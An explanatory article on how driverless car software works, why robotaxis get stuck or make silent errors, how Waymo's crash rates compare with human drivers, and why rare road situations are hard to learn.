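# The limits of AI driving systems, and how feedback helps an AI agent that is stuck

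## What a driverless car does, and what it means for one to be stuck

A driverless car is a road vehicle that drives with nobody at the wheel. Its automated driving system, made up of hardware and software, does all the driving within stated conditions, without a person ready to take over. The most common use so far is the robotaxi, which a passenger hails through a phone app. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, leads this business in the United States, where it competes with Tesla and Amazon's Zoox. The Chinese internet company Baidu runs a service called Apollo Go in China and abroad.

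Driverless cars cover millions of miles a week on busy streets. They also halt, or keep going when they should not, at closed roads and in front of police officers directing traffic, situations that most people handle without any training. Tracing a single driving decision through the car's system makes both failures easier to understand.

### One driving decision, step by step

Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 30 miles an hour along a two-way street. A delivery van is stopped in its lane with hazard lights flashing, and a cyclist is approaching on the other side.

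The car's sensors supply the raw data. Cameras pick up colour and detail, including flashing lights. Radar sends out radio waves and gets distance and speed from the echoes. Lidar uses reflected laser pulses to map the shape of the surroundings as a three-dimensional cloud of points. Waymo's cars carry all three, while Tesla's rely on cameras.

Perception software turns this stream into a description of the scene: a stationary van 40 metres ahead, a cyclist 70 metres ahead approaching at 5 metres a second, a centre line and a kerb. It also works out where the car itself is, often by matching the sensor data to a detailed map. Everything in the description is an estimate. The software might assign a probability of 0.99 to the object being a van, but only 0.7 to the van being parked for a delivery rather than waiting in a queue of traffic. The second estimate matters far more in deciding what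 the car should do.

Prediction software then estimates what the other road users will do over the next few seconds. The cyclist will probably ride straight on but might swing wide around a pothole, and the van's door might open. The forecasts depend partly on what the robotaxi does, since a cyclist who sees it pulling out may brake.

The planner compares possible paths. One common method is to add up weighted penalties for each path, such as for passing close to a person, crossing a centre line, braking hard and losing time, and pick the path with the lowest total. In this case, the car would probably slow down, let the cyclist go by and drive round the van.

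Control software converts the chosen path into steering, acceleration and braking. The cycle then repeats, typically ten times a second or more. At 30 miles an hour a car covers about 1.3 metres in a tenth of a second, so it revises its plan dozens of times before it has passed the van.

An end-to-end system merges these steps. One large neural network takes in sensor data and outputs either a path or the steering and braking commands, and engineers train the whole network together. In a modular system, the planner works from the perception module's description of the scene, so if that description has no entry for a van driver waving the car past, no later step can use the wave. A single network can keep such cues because training adjusts its early layers according to their effect on the final driving. However, engineers find it harder to trace a single network's mistakes to their causes.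 The two designs differ only by degree. Modular systems also use neural networks, especially for perception, and an end-to-end network may output objects and lanes along with its path so that engineers can inspect them.

In *Cybercab Scale-up*, the roboticist Paxton (2026) interprets Tesla's expansion as a bet that end-to-end learning will let it enter new cities faster than Waymo. He sees some evidence for this in the many countries where Tesla's driver-assistance software already works, and in a tour of 90 cities in 90 days by Wayve, a company with a similar approach. This evidence is about how widely such a system can drive at all. But a person supervises Tesla's driver assistance, and a short visit to a city is a much easier test than running a taxi service there day and night with no one in the driver's seat.

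Whether modular or end-to-end, the whole system is a policy, a rule that turns what an agent observes into its next action. Developers often train a policy by imitation learning, in which they record the actions of skilled drivers and adjust the network until its output matches the recordings. They can check the match on further recordings, but this is an open-loop test because the network's output doesn't change what comes next in the recording. On the road, the policy works in a closed loop, where the car's actions change what it observes next. If the car drifts 20 centimetres to the left, its next camera image is taken from 20 centimetres further left, where the skilled drivers in the recordings may never have been.

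### Who must take over

J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Levels 2, 3 and 4 differ in who must act when the automation reaches its limit. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but a person must watch the road the whole time and step in without waiting for a warning. At Level 3 the system does all the driving in the conditions it was designed for, and the person may look away but must take back control when the system requests it. At Level 4 nobody has to take over, so a system that cannot continue must by itself bring the car to a stable, stopped state, called a minimal risk condition.

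A level describes how the designers divide the work between person and machine. It does not grade driving skill, so a Level 2 car may drive as smoothly as a Level 4 car on a given road. *Written Testimony* (Peña, 2026), given to a US Senate committee by Waymo's chief safety officer, describes the company's taxis as Level 4.

Level 4 is also where getting stuck becomes a serious problem. When a Level 2 car hesitates behind a van, the person at the wheel drives round it. A Level 4 taxi has nobody at the wheel to do this. Waymo forbids its passengers to touch the controls, and Zoox's vehicles and Tesla's two-seat Cybercab have no steering wheel or pedals.

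The promise of Level 4 holds only inside the operating domain, meaning the roads, areas, speeds and weather for which engineers designed the system (the standards call this the "operational design domain"). According to Peña, Waymo judges its system ready for a particular combination of equipment, domain and amount of driving, so approval for one city or type of road does not carry over to another. The domain can also be smaller than a map of the service suggests. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo had offered freeway rides in only five of its metropolitan areas, and stopped offering them in all five in November 2026 after California barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways.

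### Stuck cars and silent errors

A car is stuck when it is making no progress and has no prospect of making any if it goes on as it is. A car waiting at a red light is not stuck, because the light will change. In the delivery van example, suppose the planner's penalty for crossing the centre line outweighs its penalty for lost time. Waiting then has the lowest total penalty each time the planner recalculates, every tenth of a second. If the van's driver has gone to lunch, the robotaxi will stay there until something outside the calculation changes. A moving car can also be stuck if it keeps circling a block, getting no nearer to its passenger's address, because every route it computes leads back to the same closed street.

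A silent error is a mistake that the system does not detect, so the car neither stops nor requests help. Suppose the perception software classifies a coned-off lane as open. The planner chooses a path through it, the control software follows that path accurately, and the car drives into a work zone while all its internal measures look normal. Potter reports that three Waymo vehicles entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California, on 5 November 2026. Something like this may have happened there, but the cars may instead have detected the closure and gone in anyway, which would be a different fault and need a different repair.

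A car can detect the first failure from its own measurements, but not the second. A stuck car can time how long it has stood still, or compare its distance from the destination with the distance five minutes ago. Either measurement is enough to raise an alarm, even when the software cannot classify the cause. For the car in the closed lane, the same measurements show normal progress. People can help a car that stops because its software is uncertain, but when the software does not detect its own error, the car sends no request and nobody knows that it needs help.

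### Three time scales of feedback

Feedback is information about the results of an agent's actions that reaches the agent or its developers and can change what the agent does next. For a driverless car, feedback works on three time scales.

The car corrects its own path within fractions of a second. In the simplest scheme, the control software measures the distance *e* between the car and its planned line, and steers back towards the line by an amount *k* × *e*, where *k* is a constant that the engineers choose. The car wanders if *k* is too small and weaves from side to side if it is too large. This loop copes with crosswinds, worn tyres and a wet road, but it keeps the car on the planned line even when the plan is bad. The planned path changes only if new sensor data changes the description of the scene, and perception software that has misread a lane once may well misread it again a tenth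 of a second later.

Over seconds to minutes, the car can stop or ask a person for help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes how the car sends a request to someone at an operations centre, who replies with advice that the driving system may use or reject. Waymo's staff do not watch each car continuously, so something in the car must trigger the request. A timer can trigger it for the taxi behind the van.

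Over weeks to months, developers collect cases from the fleet, retrain or rewrite the faulty parts of the software, test the result and release it. Some of the delay is deliberate. Peña told the Senate committee that Waymo issues no software update until the leads of twelve evaluation methods have reported, a steering committee has made a recommendation and a three-member safety board has given its approval. Updating the software is often the first feedback loop that works for silent errors, because the information can come from outside the car, through a police report, a passenger's complaint, a bystander's video or a regulator. The fix comes too late for the car that is making the mistake, and until it is released, every other car with the same software may make the same mistake.

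### Who operates driverless taxis at the end of 2026

Waymo says it was operating in 15 US metropolitan areas in late October 2026 and giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles*. Other counts are lower. After three launches at the start of September, Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, counted 13 metropolitan areas, and Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities.

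The 500,000 rides a week that Waymo still quotes is probably out of date. Waymo first announced that figure in March 2026, when it had 10 markets, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analyses state data that show about 357,000 driverless rides a week in California alone in September. Either California accounts for about 70% of Waymo's rides, or the total has grown well past 500,000.

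Waymo put its fleet at 3,000 vehicles on 17 February 2026. By October it had roughly 4,000, according to a Semafor report with unnamed sources, cited in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). The cars are unevenly spread. Bloomberg estimates from around the start of September, reproduced by Herger, put more than 1,200 in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles, but only dozens each in San Antonio and Denver.

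The best public count of Tesla's robotaxis is the Texas register of automated vehicles. On 25 November 2026 it listed 1,556, of which 822 were Cybercabs and the rest Model Ys, according to Tesla Mag's *822 Cybercab contre 734 Model Y* (2026). The service covered eight cities. Tesla added another 285 Cybercabs a day later. A registered car may not be carrying passengers, and Hale (2026) notes in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* that riders had logged only 518 of the Cybercabs. Mileage is a better measure of use. In Dallas, its second-busiest city by this measure, Tesla drove 608,130 miles without a safety monitor between 22 January and 18 October, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). Waymo's whole fleet drove about that distance every day in February.

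Zoox has a much smaller reach. It has carried the public in parts of San Francisco and Las Vegas since 2025 and had passed one million total riders by November 2026, as the Los Angeles Times' *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026) reports. That month it began offering rides in Santa Monica, but only to employees and their friends and families.

According to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), an account of Baidu's quarterly results, Apollo Go had a presence in 30 cities by October 2026 and drove about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter, or some 2.6 million a week. Passengers could not hail a car in every one of these cities, since Baidu was still testing in London and Hong Kong. Of the 350 million total kilometres that Baidu (2026) claimed in August, about 240 million were driverless.

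A comparison with Waymo in City News Service's *China's Robotaxi 'Profit Milestone' Depends on How You Calculate It* implies that Apollo Go provided about 350,000 rides a week in the first quarter of 2026. That is hard to reconcile with Peña's statement in February 2026 that Waymo was the only company in the world offering Level 4 trips to the public at scale. The Apollo Go figure may not hold for the end of the year. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China suspended robotaxi authorisations for several months after about a hundred vehicles caused chaos in Wuhan, and had restored them by late July.

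## How driverless cars compare with human drivers

Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Yet California called them an "imminent hazard" when it barred them from its freeways, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. Both can be true because a crash rate mostly reflects ordinary driving, such as crossing junctions, following other cars and staying in lane. Nearly every licensed driver can do these things, and people often crash because they are drunk, tired, speeding or looking at a phone. Software avoids these causes, so it can crash less often than the average human by handling ordinary driving consistently. Closed roads and police hand signals make up a tiny share of miles driven, and a car that mishandles one usually causes delay or alarm rather than injury.

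Suppose a fleet mishandles a police-controlled road once every 100,000 miles, and one such mistake in a hundred injures somebody. These mistakes would add 0.1 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's actual rate is 0.67 per million, and the company puts the human rate at 3.77. The fleet could therefore make this mistake ten times every million miles and still have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, even though a learner who made it once in a driving test would probably fail. Some failures don't appear in the crash figures. When three Waymo cars drove into the closed work zone on Route 101, the company said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit.

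### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's safety data cover 271.3 million miles driven through June 2026 with nobody in the driver's seat, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The data include every crash of a given severity, regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
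| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

In September Waymo announced that at least 841 people had avoided injury. The company estimated this number by subtracting the roughly 180 injury crashes its cars had from the roughly 1,020 expected at the human rate over the same mileage. It assumed that each avoided crash would have injured at least one person.

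The 95% figure is based on very few crashes. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 58 serious crashes over this distance, but it had about three. Counts this small vary a lot by chance, so a fleet that has three serious crashes might have a long-run average of anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 over the same distance. The true reduction is therefore between about 85% and 99%, if the benchmark is right.

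Crash rates are harder to measure for human drivers than for Waymo's cars. "We know exactly when and where they drove," Waymo researcher Kristofer Kusano said of the cars in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026), but for people "it's not as easy". To estimate the human rate, his team uses police crash reports and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. It counts only passenger vehicles on surface streets, then gives more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes per mile.

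The team also adjusts for injury crashes not reported to the police, which it assumes are 32% of the total. Dividing the human injury rate by 0.68 raises it by 47%. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

The team counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo's rate is per vehicle, like the second figure. Nationally there are about 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so comparing a fleet's rate with the lower number makes the fleet look nearly twice as bad as it is.

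The method comes from a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. In it, Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 56.7 million miles and found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%. None of their eleven crash types showed a statistically significant increase. According to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*, Waymo had 13 airbag crashes in Phoenix and San Francisco up to the end of 2024, compared with the 78 its benchmark predicted. That 83% reduction is almost the same as today's figure, so the results have held steady as the mileage has grown.

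The benefit varies widely by type of crash. In the latest data, Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against 404 expected, and 7 with pedestrians, against 93 expected. Rear-end crashes were only 48% below the expected number, at 88 against 169, and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. A driverless car has less control over whether it is hit from behind than over whether it hits the vehicle in front.

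### Independent checks and objections

Waymo staff led the peer-reviewed studies, and the company supplies the mileage, but the crash reports are public. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, requires every operator of automated vehicles to file them. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used these reports in *Rise of the machines* to make a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers.

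The researchers cut down the automated crash figures instead of scaling up the human ones. They read the written account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They put 22% of the 736 crashes reported by all companies up to the end of 2024 in the "yes" or "maybe" groups. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver. Over about 50 million miles, that is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a confidence interval of 60% to 75%. The study is still a preprint and its key judgement is subjective, but it reaches a similar conclusion to Waymo's using a different method.

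The results vary by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on only two crashes. The study also found no advantage in crashes with cyclists, but three such crashes were too few to detect a moderate difference in either direction.

The choice of human benchmark matters most in San Francisco. Waymo compares its injury crashes there with a human rate of 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. In Phoenix the two figures are 1.95 and 1.33, and the correction for unreported crashes accounts for the whole difference, but it accounts for only a small part of the difference in San Francisco. Most of the rest is probably because Waymo weights its benchmark towards the busy streets its taxis use, while Teoh and colleagues average over the whole urban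 area. Waymo's choice is reasonable for a taxi service, but its claim of 90% fewer injury crashes in the city depends heavily on that choice. Teoh and colleagues still found 76% fewer using their lower benchmark.

Another objection is that driverless cars often have nobody inside to be hurt. A human-driven car always has at least one occupant, but 31 of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS comparison were empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured the effect across all US operators and found that someone was hurt in 28% of driverless crashes, 44% of driverless crashes with a passenger on board, and 66% of human crashes. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer, because empty seats make some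 crashes harmless but can't explain why fewer crashes are violent enough to set off an airbag.

Critics also question whether the average driver is the right standard. The average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive people, and Streetsblog USA (2026) called it a "way too low" bar in its coverage of the IIHS study. Teoh and colleagues themselves write that a lower crash rate than humans does not make a fleet "safe". Waymo uses a model of a sober driver with eyes on the road to study how collisions unfold, but it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

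Two other comparisons used a stricter benchmark than the average car or driver. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found that Waymo's cars led to 90% fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles than the newest human-driven cars, which have better safety equipment than older ones. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared Waymo with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco and also found that Waymo had a lower crash rate, though the data covered far fewer miles than Waymo has now driven.

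The most important gap is freeway driving, which both Waymo and Teoh and colleagues exclude. Waymo does so because it has driven too few miles on freeways. In the areas that the IIHS study covered, 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened on freeways. The 82% and 95% reductions therefore do not apply to freeways, where California found a hazard. They also do not cover snow, which is rare in all five cities. Waymo cannot adjust for night driving because it has no data on human mileage by time of day.

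### Deaths and the rule of three

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so it takes many more miles to measure their rate. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many. If a fleet causes deaths at a true rate of *p* per mile, the chance that it drives *n* miles without one is about e^(−*pn*), which falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. Zero deaths in *n* miles therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate above 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Kalra and Paddock used a US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, death-free miles to show that its death rate was lower than this.

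The calculation gives a similar answer today. Peña told the Senate that 40,000 people die on US roads each year. Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, the latest total that Waymo cites, which gives a rate of 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles and lowers the required distance to 240 million miles. Deaths have fallen in the last few years, which raises the distance back towards Kalra and Paddock's figure. If nobody had died in Waymo's 271.3 million miles, that distance would rule out any rate above 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles.

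People have died in crashes involving Waymos. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes a San Francisco collision between at least five vehicles and an empty Waymo, which killed one person, and a motorcyclist in Arizona who hit a Waymo and was thrown into the road. A pedestrian also died in a crash in Dallas in August 2026, outside the period and cities that Waymo's data cover. Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of these crashes. But it would be unfair to leave these deaths out of the count without also leaving out every death in which a human driver was blameless.

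With two fatal crashes instead of none, the 3 in the formula becomes 6.3, and the upper limit rises to 2.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Teoh and colleagues' data give a better comparison than the national death rate, which counts deaths rather than vehicles and includes freeways. Their data contain 4,895 human drivers involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles of surface streets, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's fleet would have been in about six fatal crashes. Two is encouraging, but a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, slightly above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance.

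Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough to test for deaths alone, though that may change soon. At the pace Waymo reported in February, its fleet will have added more than 90 million miles between July and the end of November, but the longer record will also have to include the Dallas crash. Waymo has also changed its software and vehicles many times, while the calculation treats all these miles as if one unchanging driver had driven them.

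### Why nobody can yet compare Tesla

Tesla's robotaxis have no comparable record. Companies must report their crashes but not their miles, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage. The data in the comparisons with human drivers by Teoh and colleagues and by Jang ends in December 2024, before Tesla started its robotaxi service.

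The few published mileage figures are too small to settle the comparison. Even if Tesla's cars had no injury crash in the 608,130 miles they drove in Dallas without a safety monitor, that would not show they were safer than human drivers. By the rule of three, their true injury-crash rate could still be as high as 4.9 per million miles, above Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77.

Driving conditions also differ. When Tesla extended its Austin hours from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m., Elon Musk explained that the company was still working on how to handle pets that are hard to see at night, such as grey kittens on grey tarmac. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so a service that shuts before midnight should have fewer crashes per mile than one that runs around the clock, even if their software is equally good. Tesla also publishes crash figures for customers who use "Full Self-Driving", a Level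 2 driver-assistance system whose human supervisor prevents some of the crashes the software would have had alone.

NHTSA began investigating the Cybercab a day after its launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times. It had already opened two investigations into "Full Self-Driving". The first began in October 2024, after crashes in glare, fog and dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The second began a year later, after reports that cars had run red lights and entered oncoming lanes. An investigation does not establish a defect, and evidence about a supervised system applies only partly to a robotaxi. But running a red light is a mistake in ordinary driving, where Waymo's advantage over people is greatest.

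### What people do badly, and what they do well

Much of Waymo's advantage comes from avoiding human failings. Its cars "have never run off the road into trees", Teoh said in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), and they don't get drunk or distracted. Waymo's data include two single-vehicle injury crashes, against 72 expected. Jang compared only the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data, and found that single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path each make up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones.

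People also break rules they know. In Austin, human drivers passed the same stopped school bus that a Waymo did. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of the Governors Highway Safety Association complained that the public expects driverless cars to be flawless but quietly accepts the deaths that human drivers cause.

People are good at working out what others want and are about to do. Potter reports that on 6 November 2026, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break, in which a patrol car weaves slowly across the lanes to hold back the traffic behind it. No sign or painted line forbids passing, and most drivers have never been taught about traffic breaks, but they see a police car with flashing lights blocking the road and conclude that the officer wants them to stay back. On Interstate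 280, an officer had to swerve in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

Anticipating what people will do can matter more for safety. In January 2026 a Waymo travelling at 17 miles an hour struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica. According to the federal crash investigators' preliminary report, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the child had got out of a car in a queue and run into the road from behind a large SUV. She reported minor injuries. The speed limit was 25, and many human drivers would have been going faster than the Waymo. But a parent who saw a line of cars outside a school at half past eight in the morning would expect children to jump out of them, and might have driven much more slowly. The investigators have not yet determined the probable cause.

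### The argument from learning speed

Drivers under 18 in California must complete 50 hours of supervised practice before they get a licence. At an average of 25 miles an hour, that is 1,250 miles, which Waymo's fleet covers in about three minutes. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, asks how an adolescent can learn to drive in about 20 hours when machines need vastly more training and still drive less reliably.

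LeCun argues that a teenager learning to drive already has a world model, an internal model that predicts what will happen next, built through years of watching and acting. A system that learns by trial and error might have to skid thousands of times before it learns to slow down for a bend, whereas a teenager can foresee the skid and brake on the first attempt. LeCun concludes that more driving data won't close this gap, and that machines need a better way of learning how the world works in general.

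One reply is that the 20-hour figure counts only driving lessons. By the age of 17, a person has also spent about 100,000 waking hours watching objects move and people behave, with a brain that evolution had already prepared for the task. LeCun would accept this, since his point is that driving lessons build on that earlier learning. The main disagreement is over whether a network can learn the same background from huge collections of video and text. Some developers of end-to-end systems are betting that it can. Crash rates cannot settle the question, because a system may reach a low rate through a large amount of driving practice alone.

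A teenager with 20 hours of practice is still a poor driver. New drivers crash much more often per mile than experienced adults. They quickly learn to cope with most situations, but that is a different achievement from Waymo's low injury rate.

A third reply is that a company can train one system and copy it to thousands of cars, whereas every human has to learn to drive separately. If the system drives well enough, it hardly matters that the training took 100 million miles.

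This last reply works only if the training carries over to the situations the cars will meet. In June 2026 Waymo filed a recall report describing more than a dozen incursions into closed freeway work zones. It resumed freeway service later in the year, and the Route 101 incursion followed in November. Waymo's record on city streets shows that machines don't have to learn like people to drive without a human driver. The work zone incursions are better evidence for a narrower version of LeCun's argument, that these systems need many more examples than people do to learn a general rule. A teenager told once that a row of cones means a closed lane will also stay out of a lane blocked by barrels, flares or a parked truck.

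## Why rare road situations are hard to learn

Driving has a long tail, a huge number of situations that are each rare, such as a mattress in the road, a loose horse or a parade. Developers can record millions of examples of common situations, but few or none of many rare ones. How much this matters depends on how many different rare situations there are, and on whether a system that has learned one can handle others like it.

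### The heavy-tail argument

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argued in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that repeatedly driving a driverless car until it fails and fixing the fault might never make it safe enough. He worried that the surprises on real roads follow a heavy-tailed distribution. Each kind of surprise hardly ever happens, but there are so many kinds that together they pose a serious risk.

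Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week, about as far as Waymo's fleet drove each week in February 2026, and meets one surprise every 100,000 miles. Two very different scenarios could produce this rate.

| | World with 10 kinds of surprise | World with 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| How often each kind occurs | Once per million miles | Once per 10 billion miles |
| Surprises per week | 40 | 40 |
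| Average occurrences of each kind in 100 million miles | 100 | 0.01 |
| Kinds still unseen after 100 million miles | None | 99% |
| Surprises per week once developers have fixed every kind seen | 0 | 39.6 |

The fleet takes 25 weeks to drive 100 million miles. If there are only 10 kinds of surprise, developers will have seen each kind about 100 times by then, and the surprises stop once all ten are fixed. If there are 100,000 kinds, any given kind has a 99% chance (e^−0.01) of not having happened yet. Even if developers fixed each fault perfectly the first time they saw it, they would barely reduce the weekly number of surprises. The fleet would need to drive 6.9 billion miles, which would take 33 years at this pace, to encounter half the kinds.

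The weekly count starts out the same in both worlds, so developers have to look at repeats to tell which one they are in. Of the first 1,000 surprises, 990 would be repeats in the 10-kind world, but only about five in the 100,000-kind world. Real roads probably lie in between, with some faults that recur often and many that don't, so a fleet would improve quickly at first and more slowly later.

The weakest point of the argument is the word "kind", because the number of kinds depends on the learner. A teenager who generalises from cones to barrels and flares has one kind of closed lane to learn, while a system that must learn each separately has three. Generalising well can therefore matter more than driving more miles. Suppose each fix in the world with 100,000 kinds also worked for 99 related kinds. The fleet would then have only 1,000 groups to learn, each occurring once per 100 million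 miles, and would meet 63% of them in its first 100 million miles instead of 1%.

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those it meets in use. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, similarly defines an edge case as anything that the training data lacks or contains too little of, even if it is common on the road. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because it was trained without rain or construction zones, where people often wear yellow. Adding those scenes to the training data would fix that gap, but gaps caused by rarity are harder to fix. Koopman compares these to lottery jackpots, since someone who studied a million Powerball tickets would probably conclude that nobody wins the grand prize.

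### Why "obey the signal" is not enough

A situation can be new even when everything in it is familiar. Koopman gives the example of a person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". The training data surely contains many people, poles and stop signs, but the right action depends on how they are related.

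The same difficulty arises when a police officer waves traffic through a red light. Suppose an officer overrides the light in ten of a million recorded junction crossings. A policy that always obeys the light is right 999,990 times. Training adjusts the network to reduce its average error, and learning to follow officers can remove at most ten errors in a million, so training does little to teach it. The network might also learn the wrong rule from so few examples, perhaps that a light doesn't matter when a police car is parked on the corner.

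Developers can make these examples count more in training, but ten officers at ten junctions are still a poor sample of all the ways people direct traffic. They can also write an exception by hand that tells the car to obey the officer instead of the light. The software must then work out who is an officer, which line of traffic a gesture is for, and whether the officer has finished. It also has to ignore a pedestrian who waves as a joke. School crossings need more exceptions. According to Koopman, a car should stay stopped for a stop paddle that a guard holds out, but not for one hanging loosely at the guard's side, and it shouldn't stop for a picture of a stop sign on a student's T-shirt.

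"Obey the signal" is a shortcut for the broader rule of following whoever or whatever has authority over the road at that moment. That is usually the traffic light, so the two rules agree in nearly all the training data, and a high score on ordinary junctions doesn't show which one a network has learned.

### More data

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) measures what Waymo gains from larger models and more data. Each model takes in five seconds of traffic and predicts how eight road users will move over the next 11 seconds, much as a language model predicts the next words of a text. The researchers trained 84 models, each with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on 5.6 million miles driven by Waymo's human safety drivers.

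The prediction error *L* fell smoothly as the computing power used in training, *C*, increased, fitting the curve *L* = *aC*^*b* + *L*∞, where *b* is negative and *L*∞ is a floor that more computing power doesn't lower. The best use of ten times the computing power is to train a model about 4.3 times larger on about 2.8 times as many examples.

The researchers then adapted the models to drive in a closed-loop simulator, in 30-second scenarios. They counted a run as a failure if the car caused a collision, or if it ended up far ahead of or far behind where the human driver had got to on the route. Failures also fell as computing power rose. By contrast, earlier studies had often found that a model with better open-loop predictions didn't drive any better. Those studies compared models with different designs, whereas Baniodeh and colleagues changed only the scale.

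The study provides less evidence about rare events because the researchers did not report failures on them separately. They chose simulated scenarios that were interesting and varied, but total failures could still fall while the rarest failures stayed the same. In the world with 100,000 kinds of surprise, 5.6 million miles of driving would contain only 56 surprises, nearly all of different kinds. Baniodeh and colleagues note that uneventful driving, such as going straight, dominates their data.

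They also don't know what causes the floor. Part of it may be unpredictability, since no model can predict with certainty whether a stranger is about to turn left. But they suspect it comes mostly from the limited size of their dataset, the simplified description of the scene that the models receive, and overlap between training examples. If that description leaves out an officer's hand signals, collecting more miles of driving data will not add them.

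Developers can get more from the same mileage by choosing data carefully. Baniodeh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues, which found large gains from increasing the share of rare scenarios in training. Baniodeh and colleagues also found that a model can learn from the other vehicles its car sees. Ten miles of observing other vehicles helped the model as much as two or three miles of demonstrations by Waymo's own drivers. Observations are easy to collect because each car sees many others, but all of this data came from Waymo's sensors, and recordings from other sources might help less.

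### Generated scenarios

Developers can try to simulate situations that are too rare to record. Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model for this purpose on 6 February (Bloomberg, *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout*, 2026). Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive three-dimensional environments and was trained on a huge and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images, so that the simulated scene resembles what the car's sensors would pick up.

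Engineers can control a simulated scene in three ways. They can change how the car drives, to see what would have happened if it had gone ahead instead of giving way. They can rearrange the road, the traffic lights and the other road users. Or they can describe in words the conditions they want, such as snow or a different time of day. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. The system can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation.

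Older simulators that reconstruct a recorded drive tend to break down when the simulated car leaves the original route, because the cameras never recorded the scene from there. Waymo shows its model staying realistic in such cases, but has not published measurements of how much the simulations improve its cars' driving, so the evidence so far is about scene quality.

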